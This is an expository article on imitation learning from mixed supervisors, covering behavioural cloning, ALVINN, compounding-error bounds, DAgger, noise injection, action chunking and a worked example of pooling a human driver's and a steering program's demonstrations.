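# Imitation learning from mixed supervisors: cloning humans and hand-engineered controllers together

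## Behavioural cloning and the supervisors it copies

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of a person or another system acting. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning. For example, an engineer records a car's camera images and the driver's steering, then trains a neural network to predict the steering from the images, much as one might train it to label photographs. The method dates from the 1980s, and most large robot-control networks still depend on it.

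A robotics dataset can combine records from experienced operators, beginners, a motion planner written by an engineer and an earlier neural network. A single new network then learns from all of them.

### A car that must stay in its lane

For a car whose only task is to stay in its lane, the *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and speed, the bend ahead, and any ice on the road. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the car's computer, such as a camera image, which may not show the ice. An *action* is a steering angle.

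A *policy* is a rule that turns what the car observes into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Papers usually write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and commonly keep the s even when the policy receives only an observation. An *episode* is one drive from start to finish. Its *return* is its total score, for instance one point for every second the car stays in the lane.

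A *supervisor* is any source of the actions that a policy learns to copy. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017) uses the word for both people and algorithms; other papers say expert, teacher or oracle. A *hand-engineered controller* is a supervisor whose behaviour people wrote down as rules, a planner or a control law. One such rule might be "Aim for the point in mid-lane twenty metres ahead." The *clone* is the policy that behavioural cloning produces.

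### What the training minimises

Behavioural cloning starts from N recorded pairs, each a state and the action that a supervisor took there. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the recorded actions probable, by minimising this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If the policy gives a recorded action a probability of one half, that pair adds 0.69 to the logarithmic loss. At a probability of one in a hundred it adds 4.6, so the pairs that add the most are those where the policy confidently disagrees with the record. For continuous actions such as steering angles, engineers often use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. This equals the logarithmic loss, up to constants, when the policy's output is a bell curve of fixed width. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, presents both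 losses together.

*Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) points out that minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to matching the action distribution of whoever produced the data. The loss has no term for who acted, so when there are several supervisors, a beginner's pair weighs as much as an expert's. Each supervisor's influence over the clone therefore depends on how much data it supplied, which is determined by its *mixture share* (the fraction of the episodes that it supplied) and the length of those episodes.

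Behavioural cloning also assumes that the supervisor acts optimally, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. Two supervisors who steer differently in the same state cannot both be optimal unless their actions are equally good.

The loss does not include return either, so lowering the loss does not always raise the return. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of six algorithms in which a low loss on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee that the robot finished its task. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) found that on two simulated manipulation tasks, their clones succeeded far less often when held-out loss was lowest than at the end of training, after that loss had been rising for a long time.

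### ALVINN

ALVINN, the Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University and had a program as a supervisor from the start. It is also the standard cautionary tale about behavioural cloning, which Laskey and colleagues tell in its usual form. In their account, a person drove along the middle of the road and the network copied the steering. When the van later drifted towards the edge, the network could not bring it back, because nobody had collected any data there. This account simplifies ALVINN's history, but the mechanism it describes is real.

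*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that learned to steer a van from artificial road pictures, without copying a human driver. Pomerleau wrote a picture generator with nearly 200 adjustable parameters, including the van's position relative to the road centre, and trained the network on 1,200 of its pictures. Because the generator had placed the road, the correct answer for each picture was known: a curve leading back to the road centre. The trained network drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau hoped to train next on a person's driving, but warned that the network would need to be shown recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

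Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* presented a later version, which introduced the human driver as supervisor. The network passed a 30 by 32 pixel image through five hidden units to 30 outputs for steering directions, and it learned in about five minutes while a person drove. Pomerleau foresaw two problems. A competent driver keeps to the centre, so the recordings contain no examples of returning to it. A long straight stretch at the end of the session could also erase what the network had learned about bends.

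In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau argues against having the driver swerve on purpose to show the network how to recover. Somebody would have to switch off learning during each swerve away from the centre so that the network didn't copy it, and swerving in traffic is dangerous. Instead, software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 altered versions in which the van appeared off-centre or askew, and a formula known as pure pursuit supplied a steering label for each one.

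Pure pursuit picks the point that the driver was steering towards, a distance l ahead. Suppose that the displaced van, driven straight on for that distance, would miss the point by d. The label is then an arc of radius

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

With a look-ahead of 20 metres and a miss of half a metre, the formula gives a gentle correction with a radius of about 400 metres. Human drivers correct in much the same way. In an earlier study at 50 kilometres an hour, they responded to a one-metre displacement with arcs of between 511 and 1,194 metres in radius, and the formula gives 594 metres. The formula therefore produced the labels for fourteen of every fifteen new training images, although it started each time from the driver's own steering.

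Pomerleau tested the idea on 100 metres of bicycle path, after training three networks on a separate stretch that ended in a long right turn. The first network, trained only on raw video, soon ran off the right-hand side. The second, trained with the altered images, stayed on the path but wandered, averaging 28.9 centimetres right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. The third was also trained on a store of 200 earlier images, and it averaged 2.7 centimetres right of centre with a standard deviation of 14.8 centimetres. All three networks had processed the same number of images, so the improvement came from the situations those images covered.

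Pomerleau thought the first network left the road because it had overlearned a recent right turn, not because it lacked recovery examples. The altered images add both variety and recovery examples, so the test cannot separate their effects. It is good evidence that a person plus a simple formula trained a better driver than the person alone, but weaker evidence for the usual explanation that the first network failed because it had no recovery examples.

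### Two kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the clone encounters in use. It has two causes, which need different remedies.

Gao and colleagues call a shift *policy-induced* when the clone's own errors carry it somewhere unfamiliar. If the car steers a fraction too far right, the next image shows the lane from a slightly odd angle and the clone responds a little less accurately, so errors can compound over a drive. Laskey and colleagues note that a clone that copied its supervisor perfectly would visit the same states and avoid this problem, but real clones still make some errors.

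The shift is *environmental* when the world changes, and a learner can then fail even if it copied its supervisor perfectly in the old environment. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, define one form of it, in which two environments share their states, actions and costs, but the same action in the same state leads to different next states. Their example is a car trained on dry, sunny roads and then sent into a blizzard, where it attempts a normal turn and crashes. If the supervisor would pass through entirely different states in the new environment, the learner cannot determine what the supervisor would do there, even from unlimited demonstrations in the old one.

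*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in dynamics, such as those caused by ice, from changes in how a state turns into an observation, such as those caused by a dirty lens.

ALVINN ran into environmental shift when road features differed from those in its training data. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer by the ditch, which was now on the left. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that an earlier network, trained on simulated roads with gentle bends, went wrong at a sharp bend on a real road.

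Adding a second supervisor can help with either kind of shift. It can help with drift if it has steered sensibly near the edge of the lane, but it can help with ice only if it has driven on ice or follows rules that still hold there.

### Why datasets mix supervisors

The most obvious reason to use scripted controllers is that they can produce demonstrations much faster than people can. A human demonstration takes a person's time, a working robot and somebody to reset the scene afterwards. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, offers 51.5 hours of human-operated episodes in simulation and about nine on the physical robot. Park and Levine's scripted controllers generate up to 200,000 simulation steps a second on one graphics processor. Their simulated robot acts 50 times a second, so at that rate each second of computing produces more than an hour of robot motion.

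Controllers can also be consistent, which makes them easier to copy. *DATAFARM* (2026), a paper on training robots from planners, cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which more uniform planner demonstrations produced better clones. Some controllers are worth cloning because they perform well but run slowly. Model-predictive control chooses actions through heavy computation while the machine runs, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives speed and a constant running time as the main practical reasons for replacing it with a clone. A program can also be run in situations too dangerous for a person, and in simulation it can drive a car off the road at full speed any number of times.

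Hand-engineered controllers are often less competent than human supervisors. AutoRT, a system in which language models propose tasks for robots to try, gathered episodes from three supervisors. Gao and colleagues report success rates of 82% under human remote control, 21% under scripted controllers, and below 5% under RT-2, a learned policy. These rates describe each supervisor separately and don't show how well a policy cloned from all three would perform.

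Human and scripted data differ in structure as well as quality. Park and Levine hypothesise that human demonstrations keep to narrow paths, vary in strategy and are strongly non-Markovian, meaning that the action depends on history as well as the current state. For example, a driver who has decided to overtake steers differently from one who has not, even on the same stretch of road, and a clone that receives only the current image cannot tell them apart. Older scripted controllers tend to choose actions at the limits of their range or add random noise to them. When Park and Levine wrote scripts with the hypothesised human properties, several known difficulties of cloning people appeared in simulation. Because they cloned only scripts, their results bear on how each kind of data affects a clone, but not on mixtures of the two.

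### Four ways of mixing

The most direct method is to pool whole episodes, each produced by a single supervisor. In the lane-keeping example, a person would drive the car on Monday and a steering program would drive it on Tuesday. AutoRT's data was collected this way. *DATAFARM* describes a system, HITL-TAMP, that divides each episode between a planner and a person. The clone is trained only on the person's segments, and the planner still handles its own segments after training, so the clone doesn't have to reproduce the behaviour of both.

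A *pseudo-expert* is a program that supplies actions for states in which no human acted. ALVINN's pure-pursuit formula is an early example. Pseudo-experts are used to increase *state coverage*, the share of possible situations that the training data contains. In ALVINN, the human driver's data covers the middle of the lane, and the formula adds actions for positions nearer the edges.

A human and a program can also jointly produce a single action, as when a lane-keeping assistant adjusts a driver's steering. In *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026), a person operates a robot hand remotely, and a force controller modifies each command before the hand moves. Each recorded moment therefore has two possible labels, the person's command and the action the robot applied. A policy cloned from the commands still needs the force controller to modify its output when it is used, whereas a policy cloned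 from the applied actions learns the controller's corrections along with the person's intentions. Policies cloned from applied actions turned nuts and screws substantially further than policies cloned from demonstrations given through a stiff controller. This result compares two ways of collecting data and does not test pooling them.

Finally, engineers can add a learned policy's output to the training set as *self-labelled data*. No person checks each action, and the policy's habits, including bad ones, become examples to copy. Gao and colleagues describe how this works in RoboCat, a robot-control network. Versions of the network tuned to particular tasks practise those tasks, learned detectors classify the attempts as successes or failures, and the stored episodes help to train the next generation.

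However the supervisors are mixed, the clone usually receives pairs of states and actions that don't show who chose the action. Suppose a person and a steering program have both driven the lane-keeping car. Their records from the open road differ because the person cuts the bends a little and the program holds the centre. Near the verge, the only records come from the program, and they may be good or poor. This raises the questions of what the clone does where its supervisors disagree and what it does where only one of them has driven.

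## How small cloning errors compound

Even with a single supervisor, a clone's errors can lead it into states the supervisor never visited. The clone is more likely to make further mistakes there, and the resulting growth in total loss is called *compounding error*.

None of the studies in this section set out to test mixtures of supervisors, so anything they imply about mixtures is an inference.

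### The quadratic bound

Suppose an episode lasts T steps, where T is the *horizon*, and each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1. A lane-keeping car, for example, might incur a penalty of 1 for each step it spends outside the lane. Let ε be the clone's error rate, the average probability that it picks a different action from the supervisor in the states the supervisor visits. If each mistake affected only one step, the clone's total penalty would exceed the supervisor's by about Tε. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) could guarantee only that the excess is at most T²ε.

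*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the full proof. If ε<sub>t</sub> is the probability of a mistake at step t when the supervisor has driven up to that point, the T values of ε<sub>t</sub> add up to Tε.

1. Until its first mistake, the clone takes the same actions as the supervisor, so it passes through the same states and pays the same costs.
2. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is at most ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> + … + ε<sub>t</sub>, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances.
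3. After the first mistake, the clone may be in states that the supervisor never visits. The error rate ε carries no information about those states, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step.

Writing J for the expected total cost, π̂ for the clone and π* for the supervisor, these steps give

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

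A clone that copies 999 of every 1,000 actions correctly has an error rate of ε = 0.001. If each mistake lost only one step, the clone would lose 0.1 steps on average over a drive of T = 100 steps. The upper bound is 10 steps, a hundred times as many. When the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the double sum in the middle of the formula gives a tighter bound of 5.05 steps.

The loss can come close to the full 10 points. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives an example with three states. The supervisor moves from the starting state to a good state and stays there, earning one point on each of the remaining 99 steps. The clone can err only on the first move, with a probability of 0.1. If it does, it stays in a bad state that the supervisor never visited. Its error rate averaged over 100 steps is still 0.001, but it loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 points on average.

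The bound is looser than necessary for some tasks. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends reading T as an *effective* horizon, the time over which one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the episode. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) shows that the bound falls to Tε when an episode is scored only as a success or failure at the end, because a failed episode counts as one failure however early it went wrong. Under this scoring, the example clone's success rate would be at most ten percentage points below its supervisor's. Many robot manipulation studies score their policies this way.

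### DAgger

The third step of the proof had to assume the worst case because the supervisor had supplied no data off its own path. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed collecting that data with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which was presented at a conference in 2011.

DAgger begins with ordinary cloning. The clone then drives, and the supervisor labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken. These labels go into the dataset but do not steer the car. The engineer trains a new clone on everything collected so far, lets that one drive, and repeats the cycle. If a clone tends to drift towards the verge, the next dataset contains the supervisor's corrections from there.

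The guarantee for DAgger rests on a different way of counting. Imagine that the clone drives the first t steps of an episode and the supervisor drives the rest. Increasing t by one changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards. Handing the clone one more step then adds at most u times the probability of disagreement, and over the whole episode

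$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the *clone* visits, so the data has to come from those states. If the supervisor can undo any single mistake with a loss of three steps, then u = 3 and the example clone loses at most 0.3 steps. On a road beside a cliff, one wrong action could lose the rest of the episode, which makes u about 100 and returns the bound to 10. Linear growth therefore depends on the supervisor being able to recover from mistakes and the environment allowing it.

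It also depends on the clone being able to fit the new labels. According to Bagnell, the guarantee is that either the growing supervised-learning problem becomes too hard to solve with low error, or at least one of the policies produced along the way performs well.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 images with steering labels from a human player. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy stopped falling off the track. The ordinary clone fell three or four times a lap, according to Bagnell, and more laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve it because the laps were so similar. In a version of Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the labels, the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations contained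 no examples of getting free.

DAgger's labels are harder for people to provide than for programs. When Laskey and colleagues asked ten participants to train a robot to separate objects on a table, ordinary behavioural cloning beat DAgger. The researchers suggest that people give systematically distorted labels when they must say afterwards what the robot should have done, because they cannot see the effect of each correction and adjust to it. DAgger also lets a partly trained policy control the machine, which is risky for a real car.

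### How many demonstrations a long task needs

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given and does not settle how many demonstrations it takes to make that rate small. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out the loss as a function of the number of demonstrated episodes, n. They write |Π| for the number of policies among which the learner can choose. For a task that scores every step, the standard analysis bounded the extra cost, up to a constant, by T² log|Π| / n. They proved that a clone trained with the logarithmic loss needs only

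$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\lesssim\; \frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Doubling the task length T quadruples the old bound but only doubles the new one. If the task has a fixed maximum score, such as 1 for success, the new bound does not depend on T.

The improvement comes at the second step of the earlier proof, which bounded the chance of a first mistake by adding up the errors at every time step. Foster and colleagues directly bound how far the clone departs from the supervisor over the whole episode. A long episode contains many actions from the same supervisor, so a wrong candidate policy has many chances to give a recorded action a very low probability, which raises its logarithmic loss sharply. The usual argument for squared error and several other losses does not benefit from longer episodes in this way.

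The result holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the supervisor's exactly. The clone must also use the same parameters throughout an episode, because learning a separate policy for each step brings back quadratic growth. If the supervisor chooses partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense DAgger requires. Under the same general assumptions, no interactive method can improve on the cloning result, so DAgger's advantage must come from some further feature of the task or the policy.

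Foster and colleagues cloned supervisors trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. They scaled the scores so that long and short episodes were comparable. As episodes got longer, the loss did not grow for the walker and fell slightly for the Atari game.

### Continuous actions

Both kinds of bound work poorly for steering, because no network reproduces a steering angle exactly. If every difference counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. It is more natural to measure the small gap between the clone's angle and the supervisor's and ask how fast it grows.

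Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a small cloning error can grow exponentially with the horizon. An error that grows by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps. Their result holds even for tasks that look easy, where the supervisor is deterministic and smooth (it takes similar actions in similar states) and the dynamics are *stable* (the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, whether or not the supervisor is in control).

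The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own supervisor, and too few demonstrations to determine which world they came from. Each supervisor keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. A clone that did nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate poorly. Any smooth, deterministic clone that imitates the demonstrations well must destabilise one of the worlds, where its errors multiply. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, the learned policies did better at first than zero commands or random ones, but in the long run they did worse than both.

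This theorem describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues' walker also has continuous actions, but its loss did not grow with the horizon. The theorem does show that errors can still grow exponentially with good demonstrations and a forgiving environment. If the dynamics are unstable, some tasks cannot be learned from the supervisor's recordings alone, whatever the method.

Simchowitz and colleagues find that, for stable dynamics, a clone can avoid the problem by being non-smooth, using its history, or varying its randomness from state to state. They also prove that ordinary cloning limits compounding error if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the supervisor's usual path. This condition concerns only the data, and it helps even when the system is unstable without the supervisor.

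### When the clone cannot represent its supervisor

Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that some setting of the clone's parameters would reproduce the supervisor. If no setting would, the policy class is *misspecified*, and the clone keeps making errors no matter how many demonstrations it receives. Misspecification often occurs when the supervisor has information that the clone lacks.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measured how cloning errors compound on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. Their supervisors had the simulator's full state, while each clone received only the three most recent images. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the scores so that longer episodes would not automatically show larger losses. The loss from behavioural cloning grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less.

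Song and colleagues contrast this with the flat curves of Foster and colleagues, whose clones could represent their supervisors on similar tasks. They conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence than *sampling error*, the error from having too few demonstrations. The evidence is suggestive, but it compares experiments from two papers that differed in more than misspecification. Song and colleagues trained with squared error instead of the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues' theory requires.

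Their theory supports the idea in a simple case, where each observation is misleading with a small probability δ. If the world changes so randomly that earlier observations don't help, the gap between the supervisor's behaviour and that of the best possible clone grows in proportion to δT, where T is the horizon, until it reaches its maximum. Giving the clone more past images does not reduce this gap. If the dynamics are deterministic, earlier observations do help, and the unavoidable part of the gap does not grow with T.

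In the same experiments, Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, then used DAgger to clone supervisors trained with different amounts of noise. Some supervisors trained with more noise than the test environment had yielded clones that scored higher than the clone of the supervisor trained at exactly the test noise level, substantially so for the humanoid. The actions of these noisier-trained supervisors were also easier to predict from images.

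### Noise injection

Engineers can also make the data more varied through *noise injection*, in which a program adds small random changes to the supervisor's commands during a demonstration. The car wobbles, the supervisor corrects it, and the corrections go into the dataset. Because the supervisor stays in control throughout, nobody has to label a drive afterwards or let a half-trained clone steer.

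DART, the method of Laskey and colleagues, adjusts the noise to resemble the errors the clone is likely to make. It alternates between collecting noisy demonstrations and re-estimating those errors. In four simulated walking and running tasks with a trained policy as supervisor, it performed as well as DAgger with much less computation. Laskey and colleagues also taught a robot to pull a sheet over a bed. The robot was often wrong about where along the bed to grasp the sheet, so DART put most of its noise in that direction. When the researchers placed unfamiliar objects on the bed, the DART policy covered 97% of the bed, compared with 63% for ordinary cloning.

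In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (July 2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why such methods work. They assume that the supervisor can recover from small disturbances, but the system may be unstable without the supervisor. Under these assumptions, adding noise of a fixed size to some of the demonstrations is enough to prevent the clone's errors from growing exponentially. The noise pushes the system in the directions in which those errors would grow, so the recordings include the supervisor's corrections for them.

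In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the noise need not adapt to the clone, as it does in DART, and the supervisor need not answer repeated queries, as in DAgger. In experiments on a simulated running cheetah, simple noise did about as well as more elaborate iterative methods. On a humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger or DART. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's trouble to poor control by its early clones, and DART's to noise shaped too aggressively.

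### Action chunking

*Action chunking* changes the cloned policy rather than the training data. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. Modern robot policies often act for half a second or even a full second between observations. This seems strange, because the robot cannot respond to a slip during that time.

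Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunking to stability. In Simchowitz and colleagues' examples, errors multiply because the clone keeps reacting to the consequences of its own errors. The clone does not react while it carries out a chunk, which gives a stable system time to damp the error. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without feedback from the clone. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the clone commands. A car does not, because if its heading is slightly wrong, it keeps drifting until somebody steers.

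Two papers from August 2026 cast doubt on whether this is the main reason chunking works in practice. Both stress that human demonstrations are non-Markovian, meaning that a person's next action depends on history as well as the current state. For example, a person pausing before a grasp knows how long the pause has lasted, but a clone that receives only the latest image or two has no record of this and may wait forever. Chunking can help because a chunk of predicted actions can include the end of the pause.

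In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) changed the supervisor while keeping the clone's design fixed. Each clone received two frames and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many it carried out before observing again. With Markovian supervisors on four simulated tasks, success was usually highest when the clone carried out only one action at a time. With non-Markovian supervisors, carrying out more helped. On a furniture-assembly task, the researchers also reduced compounding error directly, using methods that included a variant of DAgger, but this altered the best number of actions much less than changing the supervisor did. When clones received a long enough history of observations, carrying out several actions between observations no longer helped, and the clones that observed most often performed best.

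Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found direct evidence of history dependence in Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Their network predicted a person's action best from the observation ten steps earlier. If people had acted on the current state alone, that observation could not have contained more information about the action than the current one. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation succeeded as often as one that used action chunks, so on these tasks the robot did not need to commit to a whole sequence of actions.

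Lazzati and colleagues still think compounding error plays a role, since acting on older observations reduced it. They also propose that a chunking policy works like a combination of policies with different delays. Picking the delay at random at each step matched the performance of chunking in every setting they tried.

The papers agree that history dependence matters but differ over how much it explains. Zeng and colleagues rank it above compounding error, although they compared the two directly on only one simulated task. Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking helped on a tool-hanging task even with a Markovian supervisor. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the clone had too little data or because the supervisor succeeded only about 70% of the time. The training set kept only the successes, and discarding the failures could make the remaining actions depend on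 history even though the supervisor's own choices did not.

### What pooling does to two simple supervisors

Pooling supervisors should have a similar effect. This is an inference from the definitions, and none of these studies tested it. Suppose the person who cuts the bends and the steering program that holds the centre are both Markovian, meaning that each chooses an action from the current state alone. When the car enters a bend from the middle of the lane, the current state doesn't show which of them is driving, so it doesn't determine what comes next in their pooled recordings. The previous bend helps predict it, because if the car cut that bend, the person is driving and will cut this one too.

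Two Markovian supervisors are equivalent to one non-Markovian supervisor if the clone's input doesn't show who was driving. A network that receives only the current image may be able to represent either driver perfectly but not the two combined. This is a form of misspecification, so Foster and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. If the clone samples its actions, it can begin to cut a bend like the person and then return to the centre like the program. A longer history would let it infer which driver it had been following, and predicting actions in chunks would keep it to one style for the length of each chunk.

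The harm from switching between supervisors' behaviors depends on the task. Lazzati and colleagues point out that in a fully observed Markovian environment, a Markovian policy can in principle visit each state as often as a non-Markovian demonstrator does. Switching between two sensible lines in an empty lane may do almost no harm. But if one supervisor passes a parked car on the left and the other on the right, a clone that switches halfway could hit the car.

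## A worked example: cloning a human driver and a steering program

A hypothetical example shows how pooling supervisors affects a clone. A person and a steering program have each driven the lane-keeping car many times. The person finishes 95% of drives without leaving the lane, and the program finishes 60%. An engineer pools the drives, deletes any record of who was driving, and trains a clone on them with the logarithmic loss.

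### Which driver the clone copies

Let w<sub>i</sub> be the share of the drives that supervisor i supplies, with the shares adding up to 1. Let d<sub>i</sub>(s) be the fraction of that supervisor's drives in which the car is in state s at a given time step, and let π<sub>i</sub>(a|s) be the fraction of those drives in which the supervisor then takes action a. Supervisor i's drives with the car in state s at that time step therefore make up a fraction w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>(s) of all the drives.

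The logarithmic loss is lowest when the clone's probability for each action equals that action's frequency in the records from the same state. An exact clone therefore follows this policy:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,d_i(s)}{\sum_j w_j\,d_j(s)}\;\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

The fraction is the probability that a record from state s came from supervisor i. At every step, the clone acts as if it had picked a supervisor at random with these probabilities and copied one of that supervisor's actions. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) gives the same formula for a pool of records from earlier versions of a single policy.

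Suppose the person and the program supply equal amounts of training data and are in the middle of the lane equally often. The clone then copies each of them half the time when it is in the middle of the lane. In a state that the program visits three times as often as the person, the clone copies the program three quarters of the time.

### Why the success rates average

Although the clone can switch between the two drivers' styles within a drive, its average return is the weighted average of theirs. The proof uses induction over time steps to show that, at each step, the clone is in each state exactly as often as the pooled drives are.

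1. At the first step this is true because every drive begins in the same range of situations, whoever is driving.
2. Suppose it is true at step t, so that the clone is in state s with frequency Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>(s). Multiplying this by the clone's policy cancels the denominator of the mixture formula. The clone therefore takes action a in state s with frequency Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>(s)π<sub>i</sub>(a|s), which is how often that pair occurs in the pool.
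3. The road responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let P(s′|s,a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. With the time step written as a superscript and the clone's own frequency as d̂, the next step gives

$$\hat d^{\,t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{\,t}(s)\,\pi_i^{\,t}(a\mid s)=\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{\,t+1}(s')$$

The clone's frequencies thus match the pool's at step t + 1 as well, and the same argument carries them to the end of the drive. A return is a sum of points for being in certain states and taking certain actions, so the clone's expected return J must also match:

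$$J(\hat\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,J(\pi_i)$$

A success rate fits this pattern if the car earns one point for arriving without leaving the lane. If the person and the program each supply half the drives, the clone succeeds on 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5% of its drives. If the person supplies 90% of them, the clone succeeds on 91.5%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, use this argument for an expert and a weaker supervisor. The pooled clone falls short of a perfect clone of the expert by the weaker supervisor's share of the data multiplied by the gap between the two supervisors. Here the gap is 0.35, so the shortfall is 17.5 percentage points with an equal split and 3.5 when the weaker supervisor supplies 10% of the data.

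The averages match even though the drives differ. Suppose the road has two bends, the person always cuts them, the program never does, and both return to the middle of the lane between bends. If each supplies half of the recorded drives, both bends are cut in half of those drives and neither is cut in the other half. The clone chooses afresh at each bend, so it cuts both on a quarter of its drives, neither on another quarter, and one on the other half. That averages one cut bend per drive, the same as in the recorded drives.

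### What the result assumes

The calculation needs four conditions:

- The person's drives, the program's drives and the clone's drives all start from the same range of situations. If the program had driven only on easy roads, its 60% would say little about how the clone would fare on the person's roads.
- The clone observes the full state, including the time step, and the state contains everything that affects the road's response and the score.
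- The pool contains enough drives to determine how often each action occurs in each state.
- Training fits those frequencies exactly, and the clone samples its actions from them.

Neither supervisor has to be Markovian. If the person's steering depends on history, π<sub>i</sub>(a|s) is the probability of action a averaged over all the histories that led to state s, and the proof does not change.

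The clone doesn't always need a clock. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves a version of the result that replaces d<sub>i</sub>(s) with the expected number of visits to state s per episode. This version applies to the car if a drive ends because of something in the state, such as reaching a destination, rather than because a time limit runs out. If later points in a drive count for less, the training pairs need the same discount.

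One of their examples has a single state and two actions, continue and stop. A driving version would have a supervisor who always completes three laps and then pulls in. A clone with no lap counter pulls in with probability one quarter each time it has the choice. It averages three laps, but it completes none on a quarter of its drives and exactly three on only about a tenth. If the score rewarded exactly three laps, the clone would do far worse than its supervisor, because the score would depend on the lap count, which the state does not contain.

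The laps also show why the clone has to sample its actions. Continuing is always more likely than stopping, so a clone that always took the most likely action would never stop. On the lane-keeping task, the same policy could raise or lower the success rate relative to the average, depending on which driver is better in the states where each is more common.

### When data is limited

In the exact case, adding the program can only lower the success rate. An engineer might still pool the drives because there are too few from the person alone. Li and colleagues compare the two options for a clone that stores a separate set of action frequencies for each state and time step. Let |S| be the number of states, T the length of a drive, n<sub>h</sub> the expected number of human drives, n the total number and w<sub>p</sub> the program's share. Up to constants, the bounds on the loss are

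$$\text{human only: }\frac{|S|\,T^2}{n_h}\qquad\qquad\text{pooled: }\;w_p\,\bigl(J_h-J_p\bigr)+\frac{|S|\,T^2\log n}{n}$$

Pooling reduces the error from having too few drives, but it adds a fixed error that more data won't remove if the shares of human and program drives stay the same. With 10 human drives and 90 program drives, an exact clone of the pool would succeed 63.5% of the time. Pooling may be worthwhile if a clone trained on the ten human drives alone would succeed less often than that.

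Li and colleagues prove that the fixed performance loss is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, the state never changes, one action always earns a point and the other never does. The expert always takes the rewarded action and the weaker supervisor always takes the other. No state is visited mainly by the expert, so the clone takes the wrong action in proportion to the weaker supervisor's share of the data.

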